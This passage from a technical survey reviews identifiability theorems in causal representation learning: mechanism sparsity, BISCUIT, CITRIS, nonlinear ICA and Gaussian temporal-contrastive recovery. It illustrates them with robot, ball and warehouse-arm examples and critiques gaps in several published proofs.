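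If every variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other in both directions, the graph meets the criterion for full recovery without any actions. The example of the tree, the robot and the ball meets these conditions. But if the robot is programmed to follow the ball, the robot and the ball influence each other and cannot be separated, while the tree is still recoverable.

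Sparse effects of actions can be combined with sparse links over time. In the example of the ball-following robot with a torque log, the links over time separate the tree from the robot and the ball, and the torque isolates the robot. The ball's true position may still depend on the robot's learned coordinate as well as its own, but no other mixing is possible.

The sufficient influence assumption is harder to satisfy for effects over time than for effects of actions. The proof compares the earlier and later states at points where they have the same value. If there are no actions and the next state depends only on the last one, nothing is left to vary, and the assumption fails in all but trivial cases. The system needs either a longer memory or an action that alters how the variables influence one another. Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a version (Theorem 5) that needs neither, for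 a restricted family of mechanisms that includes Gaussians with fixed variance. Even there, the strength of the influences has to change with the state. In linear dynamics it stays constant, which is why counting all arrows gave the wrong answer for the robot and the ball joined by a rubber band.

### Training with a limit on the number of arrows

The theorems describe models that fit perfectly and have sparse graphs, but do not explain how to find one. Lachapelle and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a model that learns an encoder from images to distributions over latent variables together with a decoder back to images. The encoder turns each image $x^t$ into a Gaussian distribution $q(\hat z^t \mid x^t)$, and the decoder plays the role of $\hat f$. A neural network for each latent variable predicts the mean of its next value from past latent variables and actions. Training raises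 a lower bound on the log-probability of the images, known as the ELBO:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p(x^t \mid \hat z^t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat z^t \mid x^t)\,\big\|\,\hat p(\hat z^t \mid \hat z^{<t}, a^{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over the current state and the distribution the mechanisms predict.

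The graph enters as a set of switches. Each possible arrow has a learned probability of being on, and when it is off, the network for that variable cannot see that input. A standard trick for random on–off choices, the Gumbel-Softmax, lets the training algorithm adjust these probabilities by gradient steps. The full problem is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat G}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat G\|_0 \le \beta,$$

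where $\|\hat G\|_0$ is the number of arrows and $\beta$ is the limit. The conference version subtracted a penalty for each arrow instead. A limit is easier to interpret and to tune, because its ideal value is simply the number of arrows in the true graph. Training starts with all arrows allowed and lowers the limit gradually, over the first 150,000 of 300,000 steps in the authors' experiments. If the limit is tight from the beginning, the graph becomes sparse before the networks have learned anything useful.

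In practice nobody knows the true number of arrows, so Lachapelle and colleagues choose $\beta$ with a selection score that does not need the true latent variables, and they exclude graphs with fewer arrows than latent variables. Limiting the total number of arrows is enough if both kinds of sufficient influence hold, because then neither part of the learned graph can have fewer arrows than the corresponding part of the true graph. In the rubber-band system only the torque has sufficient influence, so the arrows from the action need a separate limit.

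The assumption of a perfect fit is also an idealisation. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, a perfect fit would require networks flexible enough to express the true system, an encoder flexible enough to express the exact distribution of the latent variables given the data, enough data, and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. A Gaussian encoder that takes one image at a time will generally only approximate that exact distribution. The theorems do not establish how much mixing a small error in the fit can cause.

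### One graph for all situations

The graph $G^a$ has an arrow wherever an action can ever affect a variable directly. Suppose a robot arm works in a warehouse with ten boxes and its gripper holds at most one box at a time, so each command moves at most one box. Over a long log, the arm will have moved all ten, so $G^a$ contains an arrow from the same command to every box. The ten rows are then identical, and all the boxes can mix under the row rule, even though each action had a sparse effect.

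Lachapelle and colleagues leave "contextual sparsity", meaning that objects interact only in particular situations, to future work, along with influences within a time step. They believe their tools could handle contextual sparsity. Its absence is a serious restriction for agents that manipulate objects, since most of what such an agent can affect depends on where it is and what it is touching.

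## Theorems that use on-off effects of actions

The warehouse arm can move only the box in its gripper, yet its action-effect graph needs an arrow to every box that it ever moves. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, describe such effects with switches instead of fixed arrows. They assume that each latent variable has exactly two mechanisms, one for steps in which the action touches the variable and one for all other steps. A switch $I_i^t$, which is either 0 or 1, picks the mechanism:

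$$I_i^t = w_i(z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}), \qquad p(z^t \mid z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}) = \prod_i p(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1}, I_i^t).$$

The log contains the actions but not the switches, so the learning algorithm must learn the functions $w_i$. An action can be a button press, a set of joint angles or the position of a mouse click. A switch can depend on the previous state, so the command "lift" can affect box 3 when the gripper holds box 3, and box 7 when it holds box 7. As in the theory of mechanism sparsity, no variable may influence another within a time step.

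The assumption restricts the model because an action can pass only one bit of information to each variable, but it does not limit the number of arrows.

### Two variables and a shift of one

In this example, two variables have independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Each variable has mean 0 when the action does not affect it and mean 1 when it does. The table gives the means of the true variables and of the rotated coordinates $s$ and $d$, which are the scaled sum and difference of the true variables.

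| Variables touched | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $s$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The noise looks the same after a rotation, so without the switches the two descriptions would fit equally well. But each true variable has only two possible means, one for each position of its switch, while $s$ has three (0, 0.71 and 1.41) and so does $d$ (−0.71, 0 and 0.71), which rules them out. Other angles fail for the same reason, because the coordinate $\cos\theta\, z_1 - \sin\theta\, z_2$ has the means 0, $\cos\theta$, $-\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$, and at least three of these differ unless $\cos\theta$ or $\sin\theta$ is zero. The only rotations left are multiples of 90 degrees, which swap the variables or flip their signs.

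This works only if the agent's actions produce enough of the rows in the table. The rotated model still fits in three cases. If every action touches both variables or neither, $s$ has two means and $d$ has one. If every action touches exactly one variable, $s$ stays at 0.71 and $d$ has two means. If no action ever touches the second variable, $s$ and $d$ both alternate between 0 and 0.71. Lippe and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring distinct interaction patterns, which means that in every state, no variable's switch may be a function of another variable's switch as the action varies. This rules out two switches that always agree or always disagree, and any switch that never changes.

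### The theorem and its two conditions

With more variables, distinct patterns are not enough. The theorem also restricts how touching a variable changes its distribution, which we can measure with the log-ratio

$$\Delta_i(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1}) = \log \frac{p(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1}, I_i^t = 1)}{p(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1}, I_i^t = 0)}.$$

Theorem 3.3 of Lippe and colleagues concerns a learned model of this on-off form that fits the data perfectly. It states that recovery is component-wise if the true variables have distinct interaction patterns and one of two conditions holds:

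- *Dynamics variability.* For each variable and each of its values, the second derivative of $\Delta_i$ with respect to $z_i^t$ is nonzero for at least one previous state.
- *Time variability.* For every current state there are $K+1$ previous states, where $K$ is the number of latent variables, with the following property. If we list the slope $\partial\Delta_i/\partial z_i^t$ at each of these previous states, the $K$ lists are linearly independent.

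Dynamics variability excludes Gaussian variables whose variance never changes. For these, the slope of $\Delta_i$ is the shift in the mean divided by the variance, which doesn't depend on $z_i^t$, so the second derivative is zero. The lever that roughens the ground under the robot satisfies the condition because it raises the noise variance from 1 to 4, which makes the second derivative $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$.

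Time variability can hold when the variance is fixed, but it fails when actions always shift their targets by the same amount, because every list then repeats a single number and the lists are proportional to one another. A button that returns a variable to a fixed position usually satisfies the condition, because the size of the shift depends on where the variable would otherwise have gone.

The example with shifts of one satisfies neither condition. With two variables, the switches rule out the false rotations anyway. With three, they may not. Suppose button 1 touches $z_1$ and $z_3$, button 2 touches $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the agent can also press nothing. The three patterns are distinct. Now define

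$$y_1 = \tfrac13(z_1 - 2z_2 + 2z_3), \quad y_2 = \tfrac13(-2z_1 + z_2 + 2z_3), \quad y_3 = \tfrac13(2z_1 + 2z_2 + z_3).$$

Button 1 shifts the means of $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ by $(1,0,1)$ and button 2 shifts them by $(0,1,1)$, exactly as for the true variables. This happens because the two shifts span only a plane, and the new coordinates are the old ones reflected across that plane, which leaves both the shifts and the noise unchanged. A third button that affects only $z_3$ would rule out the false model, because it would shift $y_1$ by two thirds and give it a third mean.

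To see how time variability prevents this, suppose for simplicity that the switches depend only on the action. Compare two actions taken from the same past. If we subtract the log-probabilities of the next state under the two actions, only the variables whose switches differ remain. Writing $I_i$ and $I_i'$ for the switch positions under the two actions, we get

$$\sum_i (I_i - I_i')\,\Delta_i(z_i) = \sum_j (\hat I_j - \hat I_j')\,\hat\Delta_j(\hat z_j).$$

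Choose two actions that leave switch $m$ in the same position. The left side then doesn't depend on $z_m$, so the derivative of the right side with respect to $z_m$ must be zero:

$$\sum_j (\hat I_j - \hat I_j')\,\frac{\partial \hat\Delta_j}{\partial \hat z_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat z_j}{\partial z_m} = 0.$$

The previous state affects the slopes $\partial\hat\Delta_j/\partial\hat z_j$ but not the factors $\partial\hat z_j/\partial z_m$, which come from the entanglement map. Under time variability, the slopes vary independently as the previous state changes, so the sum can stay zero only if every term is zero. A learned coordinate therefore cannot depend on $z_m$ if its switch ever changes while switch $m$ does not. Since the patterns are distinct, each learned coordinate can depend on only one true variable.

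The published proof for dynamics variability takes a second derivative instead, and omits a term that appears when the entanglement map is curved. The argument is sound for linear mixing, but it can fail for nonlinear mixing when the previous state has no influence. Suppose the same two buttons raise the variances of their targets from 1 to 4, all means are zero and there are no dynamics. The log-ratios between actions then depend only on $z_1^2 + z_3^2$ and $z_2^2 + z_3^2$. The points that share given values of both sums usually form closed curves. We can slide the points along these curves without changing their density anywhere. All three distributions are then unchanged, but each new coordinate depends on all three old ones. This system has both dynamics variability and distinct patterns, so the theorem needs a further assumption in this case.

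### How many actions are needed

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *Intervention Design for Causal Representation Learning*, worked out how many different actions it takes to give every variable a distinct pattern. Suppose the action has $n$ possible values and the switches depend only on the action. Each variable's pattern is then a string of $n$ zeros and ones, one for each value. Of the $2^n$ strings, we have to discard the two constant ones. The rest form pairs of opposites, such as 0110 and 1001, and we can use only one string from each pair. This leaves $2^{n-1} - 1$ usable patterns, so we need

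$$2^{n-1} - 1 \ge K, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n \ge \lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2.$$

Four values provide 7 patterns and five provide 15, so ten variables need five values. One way to assign the patterns is to number the variables from 1 to 10 in binary. The first action touches nothing, and each of the other four touches the variables that have a 1 in a particular binary digit:

| Action | Variables touched |
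|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 10 |

This design fails the graphical criterion for sparse effects because every action that affects variable 1 also affects variable 3. Under that criterion, four buttons can separate at most six variables. Theorems that rely on varied effects can require $2K+1$ action values for $K$ variables, which is 21 for ten variables.

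This small number of actions is enough to make the patterns distinct, but the changes in distribution must still vary enough, and with so few actions most of that variation has to come from the previous state. Similar patterns also make training harder. In a rendered scene with six variables, Lippe and colleagues compared four fixed sets of targets with targets drawn at random at every step. The average $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that its learned coordinates explain, was 0.94 with the four sets and 0.98 with random targets. One training run mixed the background colour with the object's position, and their patterns differed in only one of the four sets.

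The action may need many more possible values when the switches depend on the state. For example, an agent might tap one cell at a time on a ten-cell track that holds a ball. If the ball responds only to a tap on its own cell, the agent needs ten different taps to affect it in every state. A button wired to the ball would need only two values, pressed and not pressed. According to Lippe and colleagues, in the worst case the action needs as many possible values as the state itself, so infinitely many if the state is continuous.

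For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover the warehouse arm if its actions are small motor commands. While the arm holds box 3, no command can make it touch box 7 in the next step, so the switch of box 7 is zero for every command in that state. The on-off model can still describe the arm, but the theorem requires distinct patterns in every state. A longer action such as "go to box 7 and lift it" would avoid the problem if it counted as a single step.

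### How BISCUIT learns the switches

The method, also called BISCUIT, is a variational autoencoder like the one for mechanism sparsity, but it uses two small neural networks to predict each latent variable. The first takes the action and the previous latent state and outputs the position of a switch. The second takes the previous latent state and the switch position and outputs the mean and variance of the variable's next value, so the action can affect this prediction only through the switch.

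A hard switch is difficult to train because its output doesn't respond to small changes in its input. Lippe and colleagues tried a standard workaround but got poor results, so they used a smooth S-shaped function (a hyperbolic tangent) and made it steeper as training went on. The function still has some slope at the end of training, so a trained switch can let through a little graded information.

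The number of latent variables is usually unknown, so the model has more coordinates than it is expected to need, and the spare ones should stay unused. For complex images, training has two stages. An ordinary autoencoder first learns to compress the images, and a normalising flow (an invertible neural network) then transforms the compressed coordinates to fit the on-off model. Separating the stages avoids a trade-off between sharp images and a good model of the dynamics. After training, the switches show which actions affect which variables. In a simulated kitchen, for instance, they show the regions of the image where a click affects each object.

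### When the targets are known

Before BISCUIT, the same group developed two methods that need a more informative log. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the log lists the targets of every intervention, but not the values they take. For example, an entry might record that someone moved the robot, but not where to. The algorithm assigns each learned coordinate to one of the named variables or to a leftover group. The mechanism of the coordinates assigned to the robot may change only when the log lists the robot as a target.

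Knowing the targets rules out $s$ and $d$. If the robot is the only target in the log, the ball's coordinate must keep its usual mechanism, but pushing the robot changes both $s$ and $d$. The algorithm doesn't need to count arrows or assume on-off effects to find the targets. It also learns which coordinate is the robot's, whereas BISCUIT recovers the variables in an unknown order. A variable can have several dimensions, such as a position in space, because several coordinates can share one name.

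CITRIS puts things that the agent never touches in a leftover group. In the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, an untouched tree would go there. CITRIS can also split the properties of a single object. In one example, a ball moves inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its position relative to the walls. CITRIS assigns the identity of the box to the ball and the position within the box to the leftover group. It calls the part that responds to interventions the minimal causal variable.

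Knowing which variables each intervention targets is not always enough to identify them. Lippe and colleagues prove that if interventions always target two variables together, or never target either, the two cannot be separated in some systems. In the mirror-image example, the false coordinates respond to the same buttons as the true ones, so a correct list of targets would not distinguish the two sets.

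CITRIS, like BISCUIT, doesn't allow effects within a time step. *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) introduces iCITRIS, which allows them. The paper's example is a light switch and a bulb, which change together between two video frames. Allowing such effects lets many more false models fit the data. Suppose two variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. A false model can use $\hat z_1 = z_1$ and $\hat z_2 = z_1 + z_2$, with an arrow from $\hat z_1$ to $\hat z_2$ within the time step. It fits the data perfectly because the arrow accounts for the part of $\hat z_2$ that comes from $z_1$.

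To rule this out, we need interventions that cut a variable off from its causes within the time step. Lippe and colleagues call these partially perfect, because influences from the previous step may remain. When such an intervention acts on the second variable, its learned coordinate must become independent of the first. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is excluded because it still depends on the first variable. They prove that a variable that can have causes within the time step cannot in general be identified without such interventions. Their Theorem 3.4 shows that, with these interventions and known targets that are not functions of one another, we can recover the minimal causal variables and the graph that connects them. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics and interventions break all symmetries in the variables' distributions. For Gaussian variables, this means that the mean must vary, which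 excludes the mirror-image example.

Many ordinary actions are not partially perfect. Unscrewing the bulb is partially perfect because the bulb then stays dark whatever the light switch does, but nudging the ball is not if the robot can still hit it before the next frame. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* that interventions on latent variables are generally hard to obtain in the real world.

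Lippe and colleagues expect targets to be available when someone has recorded an agent's actions along with its observations. This is reasonable if each action has a fixed and documented target, as with a motor that turns one joint or a labelled valve in a laboratory. It is less so for a robot that pushes things around a room, because its targets depend on what is in front of it, and finding that out from pixels is part of the original problem. A compromise is to train BISCUIT without targets and then label a few steps by hand, which is enough to match each learned switch to its object. Even correct targets don't guarantee success in practice. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed to recover the variables of a simple physical device.

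### Which actions are on-off

Pressing a doorbell, opening a drawer and picking up a cup fit the on-off assumption well. The outcome can be random and depend on the previous state, as long as there is one rule for when the action acts on the variable and one for when it doesn't.

Some simple controls don't fit the on-off assumption. For example, a remote control with a "left" and a "right" button gives the robot three mechanisms: left, right and no button. If we wrongly assume that effects are on-off, the algorithm may recover the wrong variables. Suppose a game piece can stay put, step diagonally forward to the right or left, or advance two squares, with a little Gaussian noise in its position. In that order, its forward moves are 0, 1, 1 and 2 squares, and its sideways moves are 0, 1, −1 and 0. Apart from the units, these are the means of $s$ and $d$ in the first table. The true variables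 are the forward and sideways positions, which have three means each. The positions along the two diagonals have only two means each, so the on-off model fits perfectly with the diagonals as its variables.

Graded force has the same problem, because each strength of push gives a different mechanism. This arose in Lippe and colleagues' simulation of robot fingers striking a cube, where the effect of a collision depends on the fingers' speed and direction. BISCUIT still separated the cube from the other variables, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Lippe and colleagues suggest extending the theory to switches with more than two positions and to continuous effects. *TRACE* (2026) studies mechanisms that change gradually, treating each one as a weighted mixture of a few basic mechanisms and estimating how the weights change over time. That approach would fit a push of medium strength only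 if the push's effect were such a mixture.

Another option is to log only whether a push happened, not its force. The variation in force then becomes part of the noise in the "touched" mechanism, and the on-off assumption holds again if each push moves only one variable. If a push moves both the robot and the ball in the same step, the unrecorded force makes their movements correlated, which the theorem doesn't allow. A model trained on this log also can't predict how much further a harder push would move the robot.

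## Theorems that use varied effects of actions

The on-off model cannot represent the fact that a harder push moves the robot further. A third group of theorems uses this kind of information. In these theorems, every action may change every variable, and in many different ways, as long as the changes differ enough from one action to the next. The idea comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent variables from mixtures of them.

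### An observed auxiliary variable

ICA works when the mixing is linear and the variables are not Gaussian. With nonlinear mixing, independence alone is almost no constraint. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) restates an old result that, for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. Any single pixel could therefore be mistaken for a recovered variable.

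Their remedy is to record a second quantity $u$ alongside each image, such as the time, a class label or a soundtrack. The latent variables must be independent once $u$ is given:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u).$$

An action log fits this scheme if $u$ consists of the previous image and the action. The previous image determines the previous state, so the equation is just the assumption that no variable influences another within a time step. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that recovery is component-wise if $u$ affects the variables in enough different ways. Their proof requires $2K+1$ suitable values of $u$ for $K$ latent variables.

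Their method trains a classifier and uses no decoder. The classifier receives pairs of an image $x$ and a value of $u$, half of them real and half with $u$ taken from another time step, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Its score must be a sum of terms that each combine $u$ with one learned coordinate. The best possible score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, so the coordinates have to capture how $u$ changes the distribution of the images.

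### Changing means and changing variances

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to variational autoencoders and noisy images. It covers distributions whose log-density is a weighted sum of a few fixed functions of $z_i$, called sufficient statistics, plus terms that don't matter here. The weights depend on $u$. For a Gaussian, the statistics are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, with weights $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma_i^2)$.

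If each of the $K$ variables has $m$ statistics, there are $Km$ weights. Suppose $Km+1$ values of $u$ change these weights in $Km$ linearly independent directions. Then the true statistics are a linear function of the learned ones. This still allows linear mixing, and whether we can remove it depends on the statistics.

Suppose $u$ changes only the variances of Gaussian variables with mean zero. The single statistic is the square, so

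$$\hat z_i^2 = \sum_k A_{ik} z_k^2 + c_i, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat z_i\,\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial z_k} = A_{ik} z_k.$$

Wherever $\hat z_i = 0$, the left side of the second equation is zero, so every $z_k$ with a nonzero $A_{ik}$ must also be zero. But the points with $\hat z_i = 0$ form a surface with $K-1$ dimensions, and two variables cannot both be zero everywhere on it. So only one $A_{ik}$ can be nonzero, and recovery is component-wise. With three variables, this argument needs four values of $u$. The earlier counterexample, in which two buttons raised the variances of three variables, had only three, counting "no button".

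If $u$ changes only the means, the statistic is $z_i$ itself, and the theorem gives $\hat z = Az + c$. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that for Gaussians with fixed variances, $A$ cannot be narrowed down to a reordering, because any rotation of suitably scaled variables fits equally well after the means are adjusted, no matter how many values $u$ takes.

The published version also claimed the result for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

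### Predicting the next representation

Liu and colleagues brought this theory to joint-embedding prediction, where a model predicts the next representation instead of the next image. An encoder turns each image $x^t$ into $\hat z^t$, and a transition model predicts the next representation from the last one and the action. Their objective, which training minimises, is

$$\mathcal L_\lambda = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log \hat p(\hat z^t \mid \hat z^{t-1}, a^{t-1})\big] - \lambda\, H(\hat z^t).$$

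The first term rewards accurate prediction. Alone, it could be maximized by an encoder that sends every image to the same point, which makes prediction trivial but the representation useless. The second term prevents this by rewarding high entropy $H$, which spreads the representations out. The encoder's outputs must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can spread.

To see what the objective achieves, rewrite the prediction error as the unavoidable uncertainty about $\hat z^t$ plus the error of the transition model. This gives

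$$\mathcal L_\lambda = -\,I(\hat z^t; \hat z^{t-1}, a^{t-1}) + \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] + (\lambda - 1)\big(-H(\hat z^t)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the last representation and the action contain about the next representation. It can't exceed the same quantity for the true latent variables, because the encoder can't add information. The KL term compares the actual distribution of the next representation with the predicted one, and is zero when they match. The last term is zero only if the representations are uniformly distributed over the unit cube. If a model makes all three terms as small as these limits allow, it preserves all the information that the past and the action contain about the next state, and its predictions have the right distribution.

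Such a model can still mix the variables. Theorem 3.3 of Liu and colleagues states that recovery is component-wise if, in addition, the observation function is smooth and invertible and the actions satisfy the paper's Assumption 3.2. The theorem sets $\lambda > 1$.

With this choice of $\lambda$, the proof applies only if the true variables are independent of one another at any given moment, a restriction that the paper doesn't discuss. The coordinates of a uniform distribution on a cube are independent, so if each is a function of one true variable, the true variables must be independent too. A robot that pushes a ball around violates this because their positions become correlated. The proof doesn't cover that case, even though the paper's model lets variables influence one another over time. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the problem, because the last term disappears and the rest of the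 proof never uses it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, recovery was in fact best at a setting that corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.96$, and poor above 1.

### The matrix of slopes and curvatures

Assumption 3.2 concerns $2K+1$ actions taken from the same previous state. One of them, $a^{(0)}$, serves as a baseline. For each of the others, we write down how the log-density $q_i$ of each variable's next value differs from the baseline. These differences form a square matrix $L$ with $2K$ columns, one per action, and $2K$ rows:

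- Row $i$, for $i$ from 1 to $K$, contains the change in the slope $\partial q_i/\partial z_i$. A positive entry means that the action makes higher values of variable $i$ relatively more likely near its current value.
- Row $K+i$ contains the change in the curvature $\partial^2 q_i/\partial z_i^2$. For a bell-shaped distribution, a positive entry means that the action flattens the peak.

The assumption is that $L$ is invertible at every current state. This means no row can be a weighted sum of the others, so the actions must change the slope and the curvature of every variable in separate ways.

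The proof shows why both kinds of row are there. Because the learned model preserves all the relevant information, the difference between two actions' log-densities must be the same in true and learned coordinates:

$$\sum_i \big[q_i(z_i, a^{(\ell)}) - q_i(z_i, a^{(0)})\big] = \sum_j \big[\hat q_j(\hat z_j, a^{(\ell)}) - \hat q_j(\hat z_j, a^{(0)})\big].$$

Differentiating this equation once shows that the encoder is locally invertible, which nothing else guarantees in a model without a decoder. We can then write the true variables as $z = v(\hat z)$ with the entanglement map $v$. Next, differentiate with respect to two different learned coordinates, $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_k$. Every term on the right contains only one coordinate, so the right side vanishes. The left side gives

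$$\sum_i \left[\Delta_\ell q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial \hat z_j\,\partial \hat z_k} + \Delta_\ell q_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_k}\right] = 0,$$

where $\Delta_\ell q_i'$ and $\Delta_\ell q_i''$ are the entries of column $\ell$ of $L$. There are $2K$ such equations and $2K$ unknowns, namely the $K$ second derivatives and the $K$ products. If $L$ is invertible, all the unknowns are zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so no true variable can depend on both $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_k$.

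The first term in the brackets is the kind that the published proof for BISCUIT's dynamics variability omits. It appears when the entanglement map is curved, and the additional actions are needed to handle it. If we knew in advance that $v$ was linear, the $K$ curvature rows and $K+1$ actions would be enough.

### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian mechanism with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the slope is $-(z_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i^2$ and the curvature is $-1/\sigma_i^2$. Take the robot and the ball with mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline action. Let four other actions push the robot by 1, push the ball by 1, raise the robot's variance to 4 and raise the ball's variance to 4. In that order, the columns of $L$ are

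$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.75\,z_R & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0.75\,z_B \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ for any positions, so the assumption holds. If we replace the last two actions with more pushes, the variances never change, so the two bottom rows contain only zeros. The matrix is then singular, no matter how many pushes of different strengths we try. Torque on a robot with constant noise also leaves the variances unchanged, as does a conveyor belt.

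Changing only the variances doesn't satisfy the assumption either. With the means fixed, each slope row equals $(z_i - \mu_i)$ times the corresponding curvature row, so the rows are not independent. But Khemakhem and colleagues' argument about squares shows that changes in variance can be enough for identification. Assumption 3.2 is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

We can simplify the test for Gaussians by subtracting $z_i$ times each curvature row from its slope row. This leaves the changes in $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ and in $-1/\sigma_i^2$, which don't depend on the current state. Apart from a factor of 2, these are the weights in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, so for Gaussians the two conditions are the same. The matrix above and Hyvärinen and colleagues' own criterion both show that their theorem covers Gaussians with changing means and variances, although they misleadingly remark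 that such Gaussians are too simple for it.

A design with one action per entry is the easiest to check, but the theorem is more useful when every action changes everything. Suppose each of a control panel's five settings changes the means and variances of both objects. The robot and the ball then have identical rows in the action-effect graph, so the sparsity theorems cannot separate them. If someone chose the settings at random, independently for each variable, the matrix would almost certainly be invertible. A single dial can also work if its effects on the $2K$ quantities follow sufficiently different curves.

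### How many actions ten variables need

The table compares the smallest number of action values that could separate ten latent variables under different assumptions. The figure for sparse effects comes from Sperner's theorem. There are five buttons, and each variable responds to a different pair of them, so each button affects four variables. The sixth action value is "no button".

| Assumption about the effects | Action values for ten variables |
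|---|---|
| On-off, with switches that depend only on the action | 5 |
| Sparse, with buttons | 6 |
| Gaussian, only the variances change | 11 |
| Varied, as in Assumption 3.2 | 21 |

The gap widens as the number of variables grows. A hundred variables would need 8 values under the on-off assumption and 201 under Assumption 3.2.

The numbers 5 and 21 are not quite comparable, because five values only give the ten variables distinct patterns. The on-off theorem also requires the size of the effects to vary with the previous state, and its time-variability condition requires eleven previous states for ten variables. Assumption 3.2 holds the previous state fixed, so all the variation must come from the actions. The older theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues is less strict because $u$ can include the previous image. The 21 values can then be combinations of states and actions, so a few actions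 tried in many states may be enough.

The two assumptions also apply to different systems. If a variable has only two mechanisms, every action either leaves its slope and curvature at their baseline values or changes both by fixed amounts. Its two rows in $L$ are then proportional, so $L$ is singular. Assumption 3.2 therefore requires at least three mechanisms for each variable, and a purely on-off system never satisfies it, regardless of the number of actions.

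Neither theorem applies to the warehouse arm, because both rows for box 7 contain only zeros while the arm holds box 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the variability condition directly in a real system, since the variables are unobserved.

### Recovery from Gaussian variables without actions

The theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, dates from May 2026, four months before Liu and colleagues' paper, and uses no actions at all. It makes strong assumptions about the latent variables instead. They are independent of one another, each evolves on its own, and their distribution stays the same over time. For the main theorem, the variables are also Gaussian, and all of them change at the same rate:

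$$z^{t+1} = \rho z^t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta^t,$$

where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\eta^t$ is standard Gaussian noise. Training brings the representations of successive images as close together as possible while keeping their overall distribution standard Gaussian. The number of learned coordinates must equal the number of latent variables.

The proof rules out nonlinear representations by comparing how strongly different features correlate with their next values. With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The correlation is only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the quadratic part of a representation and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ for the cubic part. Any nonlinear part makes successive representations less alike, so the optimal representation contains none.

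A rotation changes neither the distances between representations nor their Gaussian distribution, so the objective cannot rule it out. *DSReg* concludes more generally that no criterion based on the distribution can do better under these conditions.

If the variables change at different rates, the data contain information that the objective doesn't use. Suppose two variables have persistence 0.9 and 0.85. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two coordinates that each have persistence 0.875. The sum is 1.75 in both cases, so the training loss is the same. But the rotation introduces a covariance of 0.025 between each coordinate and the next value of the other. A method that tested for this covariance could find the true axes.

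Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse: within their class of independent variables with additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. The Gaussian makes recovery up to a rotation possible here, even though it is the one distribution that prevents separation in linear ICA. The converse limits where the theorem applies, because an agent pursuing goals does not usually produce Gaussian data, and recovery was worse in their test with such an agent. They also bound the error from imperfect training, which Liu and colleagues' theorem does not. If the representations have the right covariance but the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, the squared error is at most $D + D^2$, with $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is about 0.06, compared with a variance of 1 for each variable.

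### Extensions

Several papers have since extended this theorem or responded to it. Zhang and colleagues added actions and required every direction of the true state to be more predictable than any nonlinear feature. Recording the actions can help meet this condition even when it doesn't remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose two variables have variance 1, and one keeps 90% of its value at each step while the other keeps 50%. A predictor can explain 81% of the first variable's variance, 25% of the second's, and $0.81^2 \approx 66\%$ of the variance of the first variable's square. Training might therefore favor a feature based on that square over the second variable, so the condition excludes this case. If a recorded action explained another 50% of the second variable's variance, the total would be 75% and the condition would hold.

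*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) proves that latent variables can be approximately recovered for a wider class of latent distributions and geometries, if the representations have the same distribution as the latent variables. The error bound depends on the gap in persistence between the linear features and the most persistent nonlinear ones. The result still leaves a rotation or reflection undetermined.

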